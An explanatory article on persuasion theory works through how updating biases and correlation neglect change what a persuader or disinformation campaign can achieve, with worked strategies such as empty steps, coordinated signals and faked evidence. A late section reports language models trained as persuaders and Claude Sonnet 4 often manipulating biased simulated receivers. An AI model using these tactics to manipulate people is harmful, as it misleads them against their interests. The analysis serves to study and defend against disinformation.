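These figures assume that the prosecutor redesigns his investigation to suit the judge. If he instead keeps the one he would use for a Bayesian, with a likelihood ratio of 7/3, the judge with β = 0.5 ends at about 40% after an incriminating report, the conservative judge ends at exactly 40%, and neither ever convicts. Underinference cuts his convictions from 60 to zero, whereas a prosecutor who knew about the bias would still have won 43. The judge with base-rate neglect ends at 60% and convicts the same 60 people as a Bayesian. The prosecutor gains nothing from her bias because he did not know that weaker evidence would have been enough to convince her.

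The calculation that holds the message fixed is right for an article that already exists and reaches readers its author knew nothing about. If the author knows the audience and can rewrite the article, the figures for a redesigned message are the better guide, and in those figures the biases that weaken persuasion have a much smaller effect. In the model, the sender adjusts to a judge who underinfers by improving the evidence, so that incriminating reports are right 70% of the time instead of 50%. A sender who can fabricate evidence has easier ways to look convincing, which is one reason not to read the 43 as a forecast.

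### When base-rate neglect helps the sender

Base-rate neglect helped the prosecutor because most defendants were innocent. If most are guilty, it hurts him. Suppose 70% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts only if she is at least 80% sure of guilt. (With the old threshold of 50%, she would convict everyone without hearing any evidence.) If the judge is Bayesian, the prosecutor can get 87.5 of every 100 defendants convicted. At α = 0.5 he can get only about 81.5, because she gives too little weight to the high base rate of guilt.

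An α below 1 pulls the prior odds towards even, which raises them if the prior is below 50% and lowers them if it is above. So base-rate neglect helps a sender whose claim is unlikely to be true and hinders one whose claim is likely. The threshold affects the size of the effect but not its direction.

Underinference and conservatism weaken persuasion in both courtrooms. In the second, β = 0.5 lowers convictions to about 80 and χ = 0.5 lowers them to about 78. Combining α = 0.5 with β = 0.5 no longer restores the Bayesian result. Convictions fall to about 74, lower than with either bias alone, because both biases now reduce convictions.

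This helps people who spread disinformation, which mostly consists of claims with low base rates. The effect can be very large when people act on small probabilities. Suppose 5% of health rumours are true, and a reader refuses a treatment once she thinks the rumour about it is at least 20% likely to be true. A sender could get a Bayesian reader to refuse in 25% of cases. If the reader's α is 0.5, he could get her to refuse in 92%. Below about 0.47 he needs no real evidence, because any message takes her past 20%.

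In the paid urn experiments, α was 0.43, below that point. But in experiments where people updated on their own earlier answers, it was 0.88, which may be a better guide to beliefs people already hold. At 0.88, the sender succeeds in only about 33% of cases, not far above the Bayesian result.

People who correct false rumours have the opposite problem, because they usually argue for the more probable side. Suppose a reader gives a rumour a 10% chance of being true, then reads a fact-check that is three times as likely to appear if the rumour is false as if it is true. A Bayesian's belief would drop to about 4%. A reader with α = 0.5 stays at 10%, because neglecting the base rate raises her belief by as much as the fact-check lowers it.

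The prosecutor would have done no worse with no message at all, and sometimes silence is strictly better. De Clippel and Zhang distinguish between giving the receiver no information and giving her worthless information, which are equivalent for a Bayesian. Suppose the judge in the second courtroom convicted when she was at least 65% sure of guilt, instead of 80%. With a prior of 70%, she would convict all 100 defendants if she received no report. At α = 0.5, a worthless report would lower her belief to 60%, so she would convict no one. Even the best investigation would convict only about 95, so the prosecutor should say nothing. Similarly, Kahneman and Tversky found that an uninformative description led people to abandon a base rate they otherwise repeated correctly.

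### Why no ranking holds for every sender

The direction of each effect depends on the prior, the threshold and the bias. It also depends on what the sender wants, which is why de Clippel and Zhang could rule out any ranking of updating rules that holds in every situation. Their proof covers invertible rules, under which different correct beliefs always lead to different distorted ones. Bayes' rule, Grether's model and any conservatism short of total stubbornness are all invertible.

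To illustrate the idea behind the proof, suppose a Bayesian and a reader with β = 0.5 both start at 30%, and each will sign a petition for an inquiry only if her belief ends up at exactly 50%. The claim is 50% likely to be true when the Bayesian signs, but 70% likely when the biased reader does. A sender who gains 2 from a signature if the claim is true and loses 3 if it is false expects to lose 0.5 on the Bayesian's signature and gain 0.5 on the biased reader's, so he prefers the biased reader. If he instead gains 3 when the claim is false and loses 2 when it is true, he prefers the Bayesian. Wherever two updating rules disagree, someone can construct one problem like this in which the sender prefers the first rule and another in which he prefers the second.

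De Clippel and Zhang also give a less contrived example than a reader who acts only at exactly 50%. A manager is deciding whether to launch a venture, which is equally likely to be good or bad, and whether to put Abe or Bob in charge. Bob magnifies both gains and losses, so the manager picks him once she is more than 80% sure that the venture is good. Abe gathers the information. He gets 1 if he runs a good venture, loses 2 if he runs a bad one, and gets nothing if she doesn't choose him.

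Abe would like to report the truth, but then the manager would give every good venture to Bob. So he mixes just enough bad ventures in with the good ones to keep her 80% confident that a venture in the mix is good. He runs every good venture, which is half of all cases, and a bad one in another eighth. His expected payoff is 1/4.

If the manager is slightly conservative, with χ = 0.1, she stays at 80% when the correct belief is 83%. Her bias lets Abe, the sender, be more honest. He now runs bad ventures in only a tenth of cases, and his payoff rises to 3/10.

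That works because Abe cares whether the venture is good. Someone spreading a false story about a candidate generally wants the vote and doesn't care whether the story is true. De Clippel and Zhang show that when senders care only about what the receiver does, a less conservative receiver is always at least as good for them. The sender can produce any spread of beliefs in a less conservative receiver that he could produce in a more conservative one, by making the evidence noisier. This result is the strongest general support for the claim that a bias protects people, and it applies to most disinformation, but it covers only conservatism. Base-rate neglect helps some of these same senders and hinders others, as the two courtrooms showed.

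### What the bias does to the receiver

A bias that hurts the sender may help the receiver. De Clippel and Zhang show this with a firm that decides how much to reveal about its product and a consumer who decides whether to buy it. To use invented numbers, suppose the product's value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she can get 0.6 by spending her money elsewhere. The firm's best plan is to tell her only whether the value is above some cutoff.

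If she is Bayesian, the firm sets the cutoff at 0.2. Products above it are worth 0.6 on average, so she buys 80% of the time and gains nothing, because her bad purchases cancel out the good ones. If she is conservative, she is biased against buying, because her prior estimate of 0.5 is below 0.6. At χ = 0.5 the firm has to give her better information by raising the cutoff to 0.4, and her average payoff rises to 0.66. At χ = 2/3 the cutoff reaches 0.6, and she buys exactly when she should, for a payoff of 0.68, the highest she could get. Above χ = 0.8 no information can persuade her to buy, so it is useless to her and her payoff falls back to 0.6.

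The judge's verdicts follow the same pattern. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about 70 of 100 defendants. A Bayesian judge is also right about 70, so the investigation doesn't help her. A judge with β = 0.5 is right about 87, while one with α = 0.5 is right about only 54 and would do better not to look at the evidence. That is never true of a Bayesian who understands how the evidence was produced. In the 2022 published version of their paper, de Clippel and Zhang also discuss when persuasion harms the receiver.

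### When the sender does not know the bias

A real persuader rarely knows α and β. De Clippel and Zhang consider a cautious prosecutor who thinks the judge roughly follows Bayes' rule but might be off by some margin in either direction. He guards against the worst case by aiming above her threshold. If the margin is ten percentage points, he makes incriminating reports right 60% of the time and convicts 50 defendants, 20 of them innocent. The judge gets better evidence because he is unsure how she updates, even if she follows Bayes' rule exactly.

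The prosecutor might instead know how common each bias is but not which judge he will get. The string method still works if the graph shows his average payoff across the possible judges. Suppose the two groups that Llorente-Saguer and colleagues found, one nearly ignoring the base rate and the other mostly neglecting new information, are equally common. If the prosecutor knew which group his judge belonged to, he could get about 93 of 100 defendants convicted by a judge from the first group and 49 by a judge from the second, an average of 71. If he has to use the same investigation for both, his best choice is one strong enough to persuade the second group, which gets 49 defendants convicted whichever judge he faces.

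In this example, the sceptical half of the audience protects the credulous half only when everyone sees the same message. A sender who could tell the groups apart would nearly double his success with the credulous half and leave the sceptics as they were.

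## How to calculate the effect of repetition, many sources and an adaptive persuader

People usually see a political rumour in several places over several weeks, perhaps with a denial in between, and whoever spreads it can change the message along the way. An updating bias may weaken a single message but do little to reduce the effect of the series, or it may strengthen a single message but limit what the series can achieve.

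Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 20% likely to be true and then sees a series of messages supporting it, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Assume for now that the messages are independent. If she is a Bayesian, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 after each message, so her probability rises to 27% after one message and to more than 99% after twenty.

For a reader with base-rate neglect, the answer also depends on what she does with her belief between messages. Benjamin and colleagues assume that her belief after each message becomes her prior for the next, so she underweights that belief too. At α = 0.5, she takes the square root of her odds before each multiplication. Her starting odds of 0.25 become 0.5, and the first message raises them to 0.75, or a belief of 43%. The second message raises her belief to 57%, and later gains shrink quickly. Her belief levels off near 69%, or odds of 2.25,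 where the square root lowers her odds by as much as the next message raises them.

| Messages seen | Bayesian | α = 0.5, β = 1 | α = 0.88, β = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 43% | 27% |
| 2 | 36% | 57% | 34% |
| 5 | 65% | 68% | 53% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 69% | 82% |
| 20, then one equally strong rebuttal | 99.8% | 50% | 76% |

The last column uses the average weights from Benjamin's review for people who updated after each piece of evidence. These weights probably describe real readers better than α = 0.5 does, and they make the pattern much less dramatic.

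The limit exists because each message loses weight as newer ones arrive. The latest message has a weight of 1, the one before it α, the one before that α², and so on. In an endless campaign these weights add up to 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.5, the whole campaign therefore has the effect of only two messages at full weight, and a likelihood ratio of 1.5 gives limiting odds of 1.5² = 2.25. At α = 0.88, it has the effect of about eight. For a reader who also underinfers, the limiting odds are the likelihood ratio raised to the power β/(1 − α), which gives a probability of about 86% for the weights in the last column.

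Such a reader changes her mind too much with each message, but on average she is less certain than she should be. After twenty messages, a Bayesian would need 17 equally strong rebuttals before she thought the claim more likely false than true. A reader with the weights in the last column would need only five. At α = 0.5, a single rebuttal brings the reader back to even odds. A campaign that needs people to believe something on a particular day could exploit this by sending the last message they see before then, but it could not create a belief that would survive many rebuttals.

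The starting belief also fades with each message, so initial scepticism gives little lasting protection. After five messages, a Bayesian who started at 1% would be at 7%, but a reader with α = 0.5 and the same starting belief would be at 66%, almost level with the reader who started at 20%. Fading can also make rebuttals backfire. At α = 0.5, a reader who started at 20% and saw only rebuttals would settle at 31%, believing the claim more than if nobody had mentioned it.

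### When a persuader should stop talking

Benjamin and colleagues apply this to a persuader who has real evidence, which he can reveal or withhold but not fake. If his audience is Bayesian, he has to reveal whatever favours him, because the audience would take silence as a bad sign. If the audience neglects base rates, he may prefer to say nothing even when his evidence is good, because weak support can lower a belief that is already high. He might also reveal evidence against himself, because it can raise a belief that is low. At α = 0.5, a message that was 1.5 times as likely if the claim were false would raise a reader's belief from 10% to 18%.

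A lone persuader would therefore keep talking until belief peaked, then stop. An opponent prevents this, because whenever one side would gain from silence, the other gains from speaking. If opponents and journalists are disputing an election rumour, belief in it is unlikely to stay at its peak for long.

Reputations behave similarly. In a standard economic model, Bayesian customers eventually identify a firm that cuts corners, even if it does so rarely. Customers with base-rate neglect never become sure, because recent good products outweigh older bad ones, so the firm can rebuild its reputation and exploit it again. A website that occasionally publishes fabrications could regain the trust of readers with this bias in the same way.

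### Whether people neglect their own earlier beliefs

All of these results hold only if people neglect beliefs they formed themselves, not just statistics they are given. Benjamin and colleagues know of no direct test of this. The best evidence is the average α of 0.88 from the piece-by-piece experiments, but researchers calculated that figure by assuming that people neglect such beliefs.

Three other assumptions are possible, and they give very different answers:

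- People might pool everything they have seen and update once from their original prior. Two studies tested this directly, and both found evidence against it.
- People might take in messages passively and update only when they have to decide something. Twenty messages would then act as a single very strong one, and even a reader with α = 0.5 would end above 99%.
- People might hold on to their original belief at full weight while the messages fade. The reader who started at 20% would then level off at 36% instead of 69%, and one rebuttal would take her back to 20%.

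The third possibility seems quite plausible for political beliefs, which people have often held for years. It would also make repetition far less effective against sceptics. A researcher could distinguish it from the main model by giving people with different starting beliefs the same long series of messages and checking whether their beliefs converge.

### Splitting information into steps

If a reader discounts her belief every time she updates, a persuader can gain just by making her update more often. The judge with α = 0.5 starts at 30% and convicts at 50%. With one report, the prosecutor could get 76 of 100 defendants convicted. If he first files a report that contains no information, her belief rises to about 40%, and his next report can get 87 convicted. After two empty reports, he can get 93 convicted.

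Kobayashi proved that in this courtroom the prosecutor does better with two steps than with one exactly when α is below 1, whatever β is. With enough empty steps, the prosecutor could convict almost everyone. Kobayashi considers this result extreme and thinks it may call for a limit on the number of steps or a different updating rule. With the measured weights, α = 0.88 and β = 0.53, one empty report raises convictions only from 47 to 50.

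It is also unclear whether empty messages have any effect. In a 1977 experiment that Benjamin and colleagues describe, people guessing which of two boxes some beads came from became less certain after seeing a cup with no beads in it, or beads of a colour equally common in both boxes. In a 2004 experiment modelled closely on it, the uninformative beads changed nothing. Filler text about a rumour might weaken people's prior doubts, but this evidence is too mixed to assume that it does.

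An updating rule is *divisible* if a person reaches the same belief whether she processes two pieces of evidence together or one after the other. Kobayashi's main theorem is that, under fairly mild conditions, every sender is indifferent between releasing evidence in one step and in two if and only if the receiver's rule is divisible. Bayes' rule is divisible, and so is Grether's model with α = 1 and any fixed β. Pure underinference therefore gives a persuader no reason to release his evidence gradually.

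Actual underinference gives the persuader a reason to split up his evidence, because β is lower for a large bundle than for the same evidence in pieces. Five messages that each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 have a combined ratio of 7.6. If we set base-rate neglect aside and use Benjamin's averages, a reader who starts at 20% reaches about 35% if she gets the messages as a bundle (β = 0.38) and about 42% if she gets them one at a time (β = 0.53). The two averages come from different experiments, so the size of the gap is only a rough estimate.

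### Repetition and the conservative reader

Conservatism offered the clearest protection against a single message, but repetition removes much of it. A conservative judge with χ = 0.8 who starts at 30% reaches only 44% after conclusive proof of guilt, so she acquits. A second conclusive report takes her to 55%, and she convicts.

*Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* proves that such a sender always gains from being able to send more than one message to a conservative receiver with two options, because the receiver never completely rules anything out. In the paper's example, the judge starts at 25%, has χ = 0.5 and convicts at 50%. The best single report gets a third of defendants convicted. It also proves the others innocent, but the judge still gives each of them a 12.5% chance of being guilty. The prosecutor can exploit this by ordering a second test that always incriminates the guilty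 and wrongly incriminates one innocent person in 49. An incriminating result is just strong enough to make the judge convict. The theorem doesn't guarantee a large gain, and here convictions rise only from 33.3% to 34.7%.

Selective repetition can achieve more when the sender wants to raise belief as far as possible. Suppose a conservative reader with χ = 0.5 starts at 50%, and the sender reveals the truth, whether or not it is favourable. Her belief ends at 25% or 75%, which still averages 50%. If he then repeats the proof once, but only when it is favourable, she ends at 25% or 87.5%, and the average rises to 56%. Repeating favourable proof endlessly raises the average to 62.5%. The sender never lies, and no such strategy would change a Bayesian's average belief.

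When the claim is false, a conservative reader's average belief cannot rise above her prior, however many messages she gets. In the courtroom example, therefore, no sequence of reports can get more than 62.5% of defendants convicted. The proof assumes that the judge knows how each report was produced, but readers of fabricated news do not know how their news was produced.

### One story from many accounts

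Suppose the five messages are copies of one article. A Bayesian who knows this stays at 27%. A reader with correlation neglect multiplies her odds by 1.5 for every copy and reaches 65%, the same as a Bayesian who reads five independent articles. In Grether's model, K copies have the same effect as one message with β = K.

Correlation neglect can therefore cancel underinference. If a reader gives each message half its proper weight, two copies have the same effect as one correctly weighed message, and every further copy pushes her beyond the Bayesian answer. An article with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 barely changes a reader's belief, but fifteen copies would raise it from 20% to just over 50% if she gave each one full weight and thought they were independent.

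Few people are likely to count every extra copy at its full apparent value. If our reader counted each one at a quarter of that value, five copies would take her to 36%. The effect of repetition therefore depends heavily on how independent the copies look.

In the courtroom formula, β = 5 describes a judge who is otherwise Bayesian but mistakes five copies of a report for five separate investigations. A prosecutor who plans for this mistake can get 89 of 100 defendants convicted, compared with 60 when the judge sees one copy. With twenty copies, he can get 97 convicted. The evidence in each copy can be very weak, so he can incriminate almost every innocent person along with the guilty.

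Levy and colleagues proved a more general result. Suppose the sender chooses in advance how all his signals will behave together, and the receiver knows how reliable each signal is on its own but believes they are independent. The sender can choose any belief for her to hold, including a different one for each state of the world, and the probability that she ends up holding it approaches 1 as the number of signals grows.

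The sender can make the receiver believe the opposite of the truth, but identical copies of one signal are not enough to do this reliably. In an example from the paper, the receiver initially gives a claim a 50% chance of being true. The sender wants her to end at 33% or below when the claim is true and at 67% or above when it is false. He succeeds a third of the time with one signal and 41% of the time with two copies, and he can never succeed more than half the time with copies alone.

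If the sender coordinates ten signals more cleverly, he succeeds two-thirds of the time. Each signal is right 60% of the time, as the receiver believes. But when the claim is true, the sender has all ten signals support it a third of the time and only four support it the rest of the time. The receiver takes four out of ten as evidence that the claim is false, because that result would be more common for a false claim if the signals were independent. Checking the sources one by one would not reveal the deception, because each one really is right 60% of the time.

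Someone spreading disinformation usually needs much less than this. He wants people to believe the story whether or not it is true, and Levy and colleagues note that identical signals are enough for that. Many accounts repeating one generated story are close to this case, because one operator controls them all, as the theorem requires. AI systems can also word each copy differently, which removes the most obvious sign that the copies share an origin. Levy and colleagues cite what Facebook calls "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" as a motivation for their work.

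They describe the theorem as a worst case. It assumes that the receiver sees no correlation, that the sender can use as many signals as he wants, and that nobody contradicts him. The last assumption matters a great deal in politics. After five copies have raised our reader's belief in the claim to 65%, a fact-check that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is false would lower it to 39%. Correlation neglect amplifies true stories too, so if five outlets carried the same fact-check, she would be almost certain that the claim was false.

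Base-rate neglect also limits the effect of copies. A reader with α = 0.5 who sees copies one at a time treats them like the independent messages in the table, so her belief levels off at 69% however many she sees. Large numbers of copies are most dangerous when people double-count them but don't discount what they learned earlier.

Recognising a copy may not make it harmless either. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that a reader with base-rate neglect might ignore a message she knows is a repeat, or that the repeat might restore the original to its full weight, but they know of no evidence on which happens. Suppose she has seen two independent messages and her belief is at 57%. If a reminder of the first restored its full weight, her belief would rise to 61%. The reminder would undo some of her neglect without making her count the message twice.

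### A persuader who learns the audience's bias

Evidence designed for a Bayesian judge leaves a judge with β = 0.5 at a belief of about 40%, so it never persuades her. A persuader who designs the evidence for her often succeeds. Whether underinference protects people therefore depends partly on whether persuaders can find out about it.

*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) studies a sender who repeatedly faces the same conservative receiver. He does not know how conservative she is, and he sees only her actions, not her beliefs. The paper measures his regret, the total amount he loses compared with a sender who knew her bias from the start.

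Aiming too low hurts the sender far more than aiming too high. Suppose a conservative judge convicts only when the correct belief in guilt is at least 70%. If the prosecutor aims for 75%, he gets 40 convictions instead of 43. If he aims for 69%, he gets none. A sender who stays on the safe side while he learns therefore loses very little in total. Pan and colleagues found a method whose total loss, or regret, grows only with log log T, where T is the number of rounds, and proved that no method can beat this rate. As T goes from a thousand to a million, log log T rises only from about 1.9 to 2.6.

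In this model, the persuader's ignorance of the audience protects people only briefly. While he is still learning about the receiver, he gives her slightly better evidence than he needs to, but this margin soon shrinks to almost nothing.

The result does not carry over directly to disinformation. It assumes that the sender announces a rule for choosing messages and sticks to it, that the receiver's bias never changes, and that the sender sees every response. Someone running a fake news site sees clicks and shares but not votes, and does not keep the same readers. A chatbot that talks to the same person every day is a closer match, because that person may tell it whether she has changed her mind. The paper's example is an online marketplace that warns merchants about fraud and sees whether they ship the order.

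### AI persuaders and simulated audiences

A persuader who has practised on many kinds of reader may not need to identify each reader's bias. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small language models acting as prosecutors, using evidence from trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. The court was another language model, GPT-5-mini, which the researchers instructed to update in one of several ways. They trained one version of each prosecutor against Bayesian courts only, and another against a mix of Bayesian courts, conservative courts, courts that followed Grether's model and courts that favoured a coherent story.

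On a mixed set of courts, the prosecutors with varied training changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those without it. For the model that gained most, the average change rose from 41 percentage points to 46. The courts all started at 50%, so no change could exceed 50 points. Because the study starts from even odds, as the classic urn task does, it provides little evidence about base-rate neglect.

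Conservative courts were the hardest to persuade, as the theory predicts. Even the prosecutors with varied training moved them by only 28 or 29 points on average, compared with 48 or 49 for Bayesian courts. But conservative courts were supposed to put at least half the weight on their starting belief, which would have limited the movement to 25 points. GPT-5-mini apparently did not follow the rule exactly, so these results probably understate how well true conservatism would have protected the courts.

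Cheng and colleagues also estimated α and β from the verdicts in 446 historical court sessions and gave those weights to the simulated courts. In these courts, varied training raised the average change from 26 points to 44 for one prosecutor and from 20 to 34 for another, but lowered it from 42 to 39 for the third. Practice on varied audiences seems to help more often than not, but it does not reliably overcome every bias.

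In two games from the same paper, in which one model tries to manipulate another, Claude Sonnet 4 posed little risk to simulated Bayesians but often manipulated other receivers, especially those that followed Grether's model. A safety test for dangerous persuasion would have missed this if it had used only rational receivers.

An earlier simulation looked at which starting beliefs leave the most room for persuasion. In the courtroom with a Bayesian judge, the prosecutor gains 20 convictions per 100 defendants if the judge's prior probability of guilt is 10%, and 90 if it is 45%. At 50% the prosecutor gains nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. If people have different thresholds, persuasion should on average have the most effect on those whose starting beliefs are somewhere in the middle.

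Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had AI systems try to persuade a simulated receiver of claims from online debates. The receiver gave its opinion on a seven-point scale. The gains were generally largest when the receiver's initial confidence in the claim was medium to high. Cheng and You consider this close to the theory, but it matches only partly, because the theory predicts small gains among receivers who are already convinced.

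Cheng and You also compared one round of persuasion with three. The best persuader, DeepSeek-R1, moved the receiver by 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 points in three. This difference may not mean that persuasion works better in steps, because a persuader with three rounds can say more and respond to objections. The result also depended heavily on the receiver. With a different language model as the receiver, DeepSeek-R1 moved it by 1.48 points in one round and 1.81 in three, so the extra rounds added much less.

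Neither study tested persuasion on humans. Cheng and You recruited 45 people, but only to judge whether the simulated receiver's changes of opinion looked reasonable, and Cheng and colleagues used human annotators to check the strength of the evidence. One language model can be six times as easy to persuade as another in a single round, so neither is a safe guide to how far the same arguments would move a person. The simulations do show that an AI persuader can improve by practising on biased audiences, so we should be wary of any estimate of a bias's protective effect that assumes the message will stay the same.

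## Where AI-written text departs from the economic models

In the courtroom model, the prosecutor announces how he will investigate, the judge knows how much each report should count as evidence, and both start with the same estimate of guilt. A disinformation campaign meets none of these conditions. Removing some of them should make readers harder to persuade, while removing others makes readers much easier to persuade.

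### Checking the assumptions

The economic model assumes that the sender commits to a rule for producing evidence. The operator of a campaign makes no such commitment, so he can decide what to publish after he knows the truth and change his mind later. A language model does follow written instructions, which are a kind of rule, but the operator can rewrite them at any time.

A reader who understood this would have good reason to ignore him. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested the idea with a laboratory version of the courtroom. A ball was drawn from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender first announced how often she would say "red", "blue" or nothing for each colour. She then saw the ball and could secretly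 change her plan. In one version, the computer used the announced plan 20% of the time and the secret one otherwise. In a second version it used the announced plan 80% of the time, and in a third the announced plan was binding. Both players knew these probabilities.

If the announced plan counts less than half the time and the sender is free to lie, the theory predicts that her messages will convey nothing and that the receiver will always guess blue. Fréchette and colleagues had 384 students play 25 paid rounds each and measured how much a Bayesian could have learned from the senders, on a scale where 0 is nothing and 1 is the exact colour. When the announced plan counted 80% of the time, announced plans scored 0.43, while the secret revisions, which applied once senders had seen the ball, scored 0.02. In a version where senders could stay silent but not lie, the secret revisions scored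 0.99.

In preliminary results from 2017, Fréchette and colleagues found that receivers did not completely discount worthless messages. When the announced plan counted only 20% of the time and senders could lie, a Bayesian would have learned nothing from the messages, but receivers who saw "red" still guessed red 37% of the time. Some of that may be carelessness, but the literal wording also had an effect of its own, which most of the economic models do not allow. A "blue" message made receivers 11 to 18 percentage points less likely to guess red than a "red" message that should have left them with the same belief.

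The judge also knows the prosecutor's rule for producing reports, and only this knowledge limits the prosecutor to 60 convictions. A campaign gains a great deal by hiding its rule from its audience. If the prosecutor announces the investigation that wins him 60 convictions but secretly files an incriminating report on all 100 defendants, a Bayesian judge who believes the announcement convicts all 100, including 70 innocent people instead of 30.

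In the model, the likelihood ratio of the evidence is also common knowledge. But someone reading a story on an unfamiliar website has to guess the true ratio, and the operator wants her to guess too high.

A campaign also breaks the assumption of a shared prior, but this affects the calculations least. An operator who invents a story knows it is false, while readers may give it any probability. We can use each reader's own prior and, since all the operator's claims are false, count only the convictions of innocent people as successes.

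### Convincing text that is worthless as evidence

A long article full of names, dates and quotations used to be some evidence that a claim was true, because reporting real details was easier than inventing them and keeping them consistent. A language model can write a fluent, detailed case for a false claim about as easily as for a true one, so if people ask it for both, the text by itself has a likelihood ratio near 1.

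Suppose that 10 of 1,000 claims are true and 990 are false (the figures are invented), and that detailed articles once appeared for half of the true claims and a twentieth of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 10. Then 5 of about 55 articles, or 9%, would be accurate. If AI systems raise the share of false claims with such articles to half, there are 5 accurate articles and 495 inaccurate ones. Finding an article then gives a reader no evidence about whether its claim is true, so her belief should stay at 1%.

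The ratio will rarely be exactly 1. It would be a little higher because some AI systems refuse to argue for some falsehoods and because false claims have fewer real documents behind them. It could be lower if operators order articles mainly for false claims, since a polished article from an unknown source would then be a reason for doubt. Some texts also cite outside evidence, such as a court case number. The number is as easy to invent as the rest of the article, but a reader who looks it up gets real evidence.

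As in the mayoral example, a reader whom such an article convinces has misjudged the evidence rather than misapplied her updating rule. If the true ratio is 1, no value of β describes her mistake, because 1 raised to any power is 1. If the true ratio were 1.1 and she treated it as 10, she would appear to have a β of about 24, whereas the highest estimate among the piece-by-piece urn experiments in Benjamin's review was 1.23.

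The two kinds of error can combine. Suppose a claim has a base rate of 1%, and a generated article about it seems ten times more likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false. The table shows what four readers would believe if they accepted that impression, and what they would believe if they realised that the article provided no evidence either way.

| Reader | Thinks the ratio is 10 | Knows the ratio is 1 |
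|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | 9% | 1% |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.5) | 50% | 9% |
| Underinference (β = 0.5) | 3% | 1% |
| Both (α = β = 0.5) | 24% | 9% |

The right answer for all of them is 1%. Misjudging the article takes a Bayesian to 9%, and so does base-rate neglect in a reader who judges the article correctly. Together the two errors take a reader to 50%, because each multiplies her odds by about ten. (The right-hand column assumes that people neglect a base rate even when they know the evidence is worthless, and experiments disagree about that.)

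A Bayesian who overrated the article will return to her 1% prior once she learns that anyone could have generated it. A reader who neglects base rates may already know this, and needs to be reminded how rarely such claims are true.

Underinference protects people in this example. The reader with β = 0.5 treats an apparent ratio of 10 as about 3, which is still too high but much closer to the truth, so she ends at 3% instead of 9%.

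Underinference protects less against someone who can fabricate evidence. The judge with β = 0.5 cut convictions from 60 to 43 only because the prosecutor had to produce stronger reports honestly. She convicts only when a report seems at least 5.4 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. A prosecutor who can fake such reports without her knowing gets all 100 defendants convicted. Underinference then protects people only from claims so implausible that no text could seem like strong enough evidence. For a claim with a prior of 1%, a Bayesian reaches 50% once the evidence seems 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A reader with β = 0.5 would need a ratio of about 9,800, and it is hard to imagine an article that convincing.

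### Misjudged evidence in the laboratory

Knapp and Stelzeneder (2026), in *The impact of misinformation on consumer choices*, tried to separate wrong beliefs about credibility from errors in Bayesian reasoning. They gave 200 senders envelopes, half containing $5 and half empty. A sender with an empty envelope could label it honestly or claim that it contained $5, and earned $3 if the receiver opened it. Of these senders, 57% lied. An envelope labelled as full therefore had a 64% chance of containing the money.

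Receivers named the lowest price they would accept for such an envelope, then did the same for a lottery ticket with a 64% chance of winning $5. Since the two are worth the same, Knapp and Stelzeneder treated any gap between the prices as a mistake in valuing the envelope. The average gap was $0.77. They told some receivers how many senders had lied, gave others a slider that did the Bayesian calculation, and gave a third group both.

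Neither kind of help clearly worked. The gap shrank by 18 cents for people who knew the lying rate, 12 cents for those with the slider and 16 cents for those with both, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The study had only a 19% to 37% chance of detecting effects of this size, so it does not rule out that such help works. For people with both kinds of help, the envelope and the lottery ticket were the same problem with the same information, yet a gap of about 60 cents remained. Most of the original 77-cent gap therefore probably reflects people's uncertainty about what a gamble is worth to them, rather than either of the errors the experiment was designed to separate.

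The receivers were not especially gullible. On average they estimated that 56% of senders had lied, although about half of them had seen the true figure. They priced the envelopes at $3.16 and the lottery tickets at $3.13. But they knew that half the envelopes were empty and exactly what a sender stood to gain by lying, whereas readers of an anonymous article know neither the prior odds that its claim is true nor what its author stood to gain by lying.

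The help may also benefit some people much more than others. Among receivers who correctly answered all three questions on a test of careful reasoning, both kinds of help together cut the 94-cent gap by 55 cents, but they had no measurable effect on the rest. Knapp and Stelzeneder found this difference by splitting the sample in several exploratory ways, so it needs to be replicated. A warning label that worked only for careful reasoners would fail to help many of the people who most need it.

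People seem to do worse when a sender can build up their trust. In an experiment in Paris, each receiver got 20 messages from the same sender and learned after each one whether it was true. The fifth message counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The others were people who earned more the further they misled the receiver. Receivers did not know about this incentive, but they knew that human senders lied about half the time overall.

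About 28% of the human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth message, twice the share that the standard theory of fully strategic players predicts. These senders averaged 361 points over the first five messages, compared with 292 for senders who had lied earlier. Among receivers who had seen four true messages, 57% trusted the fifth even more, and only 24% became more cautious.

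The researchers' explanation is that most receivers reasoned coarsely, as if a human sender were equally likely to lie at every stage. If that were so, the computer would be twice as likely as a human to send a true message at each stage. Four true messages would then multiply the odds that the sender was the computer by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1, making the receiver 80% sure of it. This reasoning applies Bayes' rule correctly but uses the wrong likelihood ratio, because people who planned to cheat on the fifth message told the truth until then. Of every 100 senders, 20 were computers and about 22 were people following this plan.

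When the researchers told receivers what the senders earned, the tactic still gave senders an advantage in the first two plays of the game, but no clear advantage in the next three. So experience helped once people knew the sender's motives. But unlike most readers of political news, these receivers found out after every message whether it was true.

### How true content helps a false item

The Paris senders relied on their own record of honesty. A false item can also gain credibility from the true items around it. In the envelope case, if only one in ten senders with an empty envelope had lied, a $5 label would have been right 91% of the time. A receiver who knew this but could not tell the labels apart would be 91% confident in every $5 label, including the false ones. She should be 64% confident at the actual rate of lying, and 50% confident if every sender lied.

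A false story is therefore most believable where false stories are rare, so a single fabrication in a legitimate local newspaper is more worrying than the same text on a site known for inventing things. Flooding a site or a feed with fabrications should make each one less persuasive, provided that readers notice, but the total effect can still grow. With 100 empty envelopes, 100 lies that people consider 50% likely to be true produce much more misplaced confidence than ten lies that they consider 91% likely to be true.

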